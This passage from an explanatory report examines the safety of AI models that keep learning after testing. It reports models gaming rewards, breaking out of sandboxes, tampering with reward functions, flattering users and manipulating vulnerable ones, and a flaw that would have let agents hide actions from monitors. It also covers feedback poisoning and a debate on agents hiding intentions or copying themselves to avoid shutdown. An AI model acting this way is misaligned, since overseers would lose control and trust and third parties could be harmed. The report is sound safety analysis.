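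For a large model that few people use directly, training compute is the next limit. The middle estimate would add 13% to the public text. A balanced model trained on both would have about 17 trillion parameters and need 27% more compute than the 15-trillion-parameter model trained on public text alone. That smaller model would already need about 540 times as much compute as the largest training runs of 2023. The shortage of new information would limit model size only once developers could train at that scale, which Villalobos and colleagues expected around 2028.

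The cost of running models may make the text shortage come sooner, though, because it pushes developers toward smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In the next few years, then, data from use is more likely to improve models of about the present size than to make larger ones worthwhile. The middle estimate of 38 trillion tokens a year is more than twice the largest training dataset that Villalobos and colleagues knew of in 2024.

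In law, medicine and business, where outcomes are slow or private, information is already the first limit on learning from use. A larger model might learn more from the few results that come back, but more parameters or chips would not bring those results sooner.

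## Safety of models that change after testing

A developer that trains a model on records of its use changes a model it has already tested. Even if the new training caused no forgetting and feedback were plentiful, the developer would still need to know that the updated model was safe.

### What a test result covers

Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it refuses dangerous requests, how much it could help someone build a weapon and whether it stays within its instructions. The results apply only to the weights that were tested, so after an update the developer has evidence only about an earlier version. Most small updates probably change little, but it is hard to tell which ones will change more. One of the Qwen3.5 models, for example, edited its own weights and ruined its ability in mathematics.

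Repeating automated tests is fairly cheap. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a certain rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, a developer needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n such sessions is about 3/n. At 14,200 tokens each, the average for Zhang and colleagues' terminal recordings, those sessions would use 426 million tokens and cost about $420 at ITPro's average market price. Testing 12 updates a day, the most that Cursor's two-hour cycle allows, would cost about $5,000 daily.

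Expert assessment can't keep up with models that change so quickly. OpenAI, for instance, tested the hacking ability of its GPT-6 Astra model by having specialists direct it against a well-protected browser and operating system. Automated tests also cost more if users get different models, because each model has to be tested. If a million people each had a model that learned overnight from their own work, running the same test on every model would cost about $420 million a night.

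Rules based on the size of a training run would miss most of these changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million new tokens a night takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ would take over two million nights of updates. An agent that learns by keeping notes uses no training compute, although notes changed what the agents on the simulated island could do.

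### Further training can weaken safety

During training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior depends on the same weights as everything else the model learns, so training on something new can overwrite it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made two chat models comply with harmful requests more often.

New training on one task can also make a model behave badly on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the cause seems to be the deceit rather than the insecure code itself.

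Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a test closer to learning from experience. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments in which a model could earn the reward by cheating. It then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

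Anthropic chose these environments for their flaws, so the test doesn't show how much harm a few flawed ones would do in a normal mixture. But flawed environments are common. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A model that learned from live use would be training in its customers' workplaces, which nobody has checked for ways to earn a reward by cheating.

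### Manipulated feedback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like praise, so the ratings had rewarded it, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off.

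Training a model on user ratings can also teach it to manipulate only a few people. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest, so an average score over all users would hardly show the problem.

Outsiders can also manipulate a model that learns from user feedback. Under the rewards in Cursor's example, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward if programmers accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose programmers ask for help with an obscure software library 100 times a day and always reject a certain unsafe suggestion. An attacker who adds 34 fake requests a day and accepts the suggestion each time raises the acceptance rate to 34/134, or just over 25%. Training would then favor the unsafe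 suggestion, even though the fake requests would be a tiny fraction of Cursor's traffic. This is only an illustration, since a company could filter out suspicious accounts.

### Can an agent's goals be corrected as it learns?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which stop reasoning like humans may be harder to interpret. But they also argue that learning makes an agent safer in some ways. Unlike a fixed system, a learning agent can adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society. It could also notice that its behavior is worrying or upsetting people and change that behavior.

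They make a similar claim about rewards. If an agent were rewarded for the number of paperclips it produces, the system could revise that reward when people show concern, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and change those goals when someone games them.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe goals, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly by reinforcement, but says that the plan for steering it would fail. He asks how an agent could maximize each signal that Silver and Sutton suggest. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction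 could force the user to report being satisfied.

Silver and Sutton propose an outer loop that adjusts the reward according to user feedback. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't prevent dangerous behavior, because the loop only chooses among combinations of signals, and every combination would reward such behavior if a capable enough agent pursued it. A developer can normally switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again, but an agent that plans well enough would treat this as an obstacle and might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

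Byrnes does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. Most people care about others for their own sake, so some reward function in the brain must produce this, but nobody knows how it works. He considers today's language models less worrying because they inherit much of their behavior from human text. He is predicting how future agents will behave, and he offers no experiment that tests the prediction. The weakest step in his argument is from the claim that a reward can be gamed to the claim that the agent will care about nothing else, because what an agent ends up wanting depends on its training as well as its reward function.

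Sutton responded on X within days, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes hasn't changed his position since. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, he argued that reward functions for such agents are hard to get right because developers write them in code rather than in ordinary language. In December 2025 he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions.

The experience of 2026 partly supports each side. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company went back to a version from before the behavior appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments. This is the stepwise correction that Silver and Sutton describe, except that people, rather than the agent,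 noticed the problem. But the model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments tried to get around its monitors, which is an early form of the behavior Byrnes warned about, though he had worried less about language models. In a comment under his 2025 post, he expected companies to fix the cheating seen at the time very soon and without new ideas, which was too optimistic.

### The training pauses of 2026

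In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox through an unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without help. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest reinforcement learning run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

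On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic blames weak security and two faults in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a program that detects and blocks escape attempts.

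OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and barred internet access before it resumed training.

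Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei, the CEO, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that smaller-scale research continues.

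| Company | What it stopped | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, up to late August | Most resumed by August 31, with some still awaiting review then |
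| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | September 20 to October 1 | Resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November | On hold until at least January |

These pauses concerned models still in development, so they are only indirect evidence about models that learn after release. But they do show a conflict with Silver and Sutton's goal of having agents act freely in the world and learn from what happens, because OpenAI made its training safer by cutting off one of the main ways an agent can do that.

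### Safeguards for a model that keeps changing

One safeguard is to approve each change before it takes effect. The companies already do this for parts of the process. Anthropic certifies every repaired environment before using it in training again, and OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behavior throughout training rather than only at the end. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before every new training run and before using a model internally. These rules are all designed for occasional large steps. In 14 days, a product with Cursor's two-hour cycle could go through 168 versions, so only automated checks could approve each one.

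Another safeguard is to retest models on a schedule. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the company's safety policy. A model that changed every night would go through roughly 90 to 180 versions between reports.

Continuous monitoring can partly make up for outdated tests because it checks what a model does, whichever version is running. OpenAI's system examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. In a pilot review in 2026, however, the evaluation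 groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

Developers also keep earlier versions of a model so that they can undo a change, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works if someone notices the problem soon enough, but it also discards anything useful the model learned in the meantime. A developer that has kept its data can remove the bad examples and train again. Oak Lab couldn't do this because it wants its agents to learn without storing data, so they would have to go through the experience again. For an agent that learns through notes, the developer can delete a single bad note, as the researchers did on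 the simulated island. But restoring an old version doesn't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as breaking into another company's systems.
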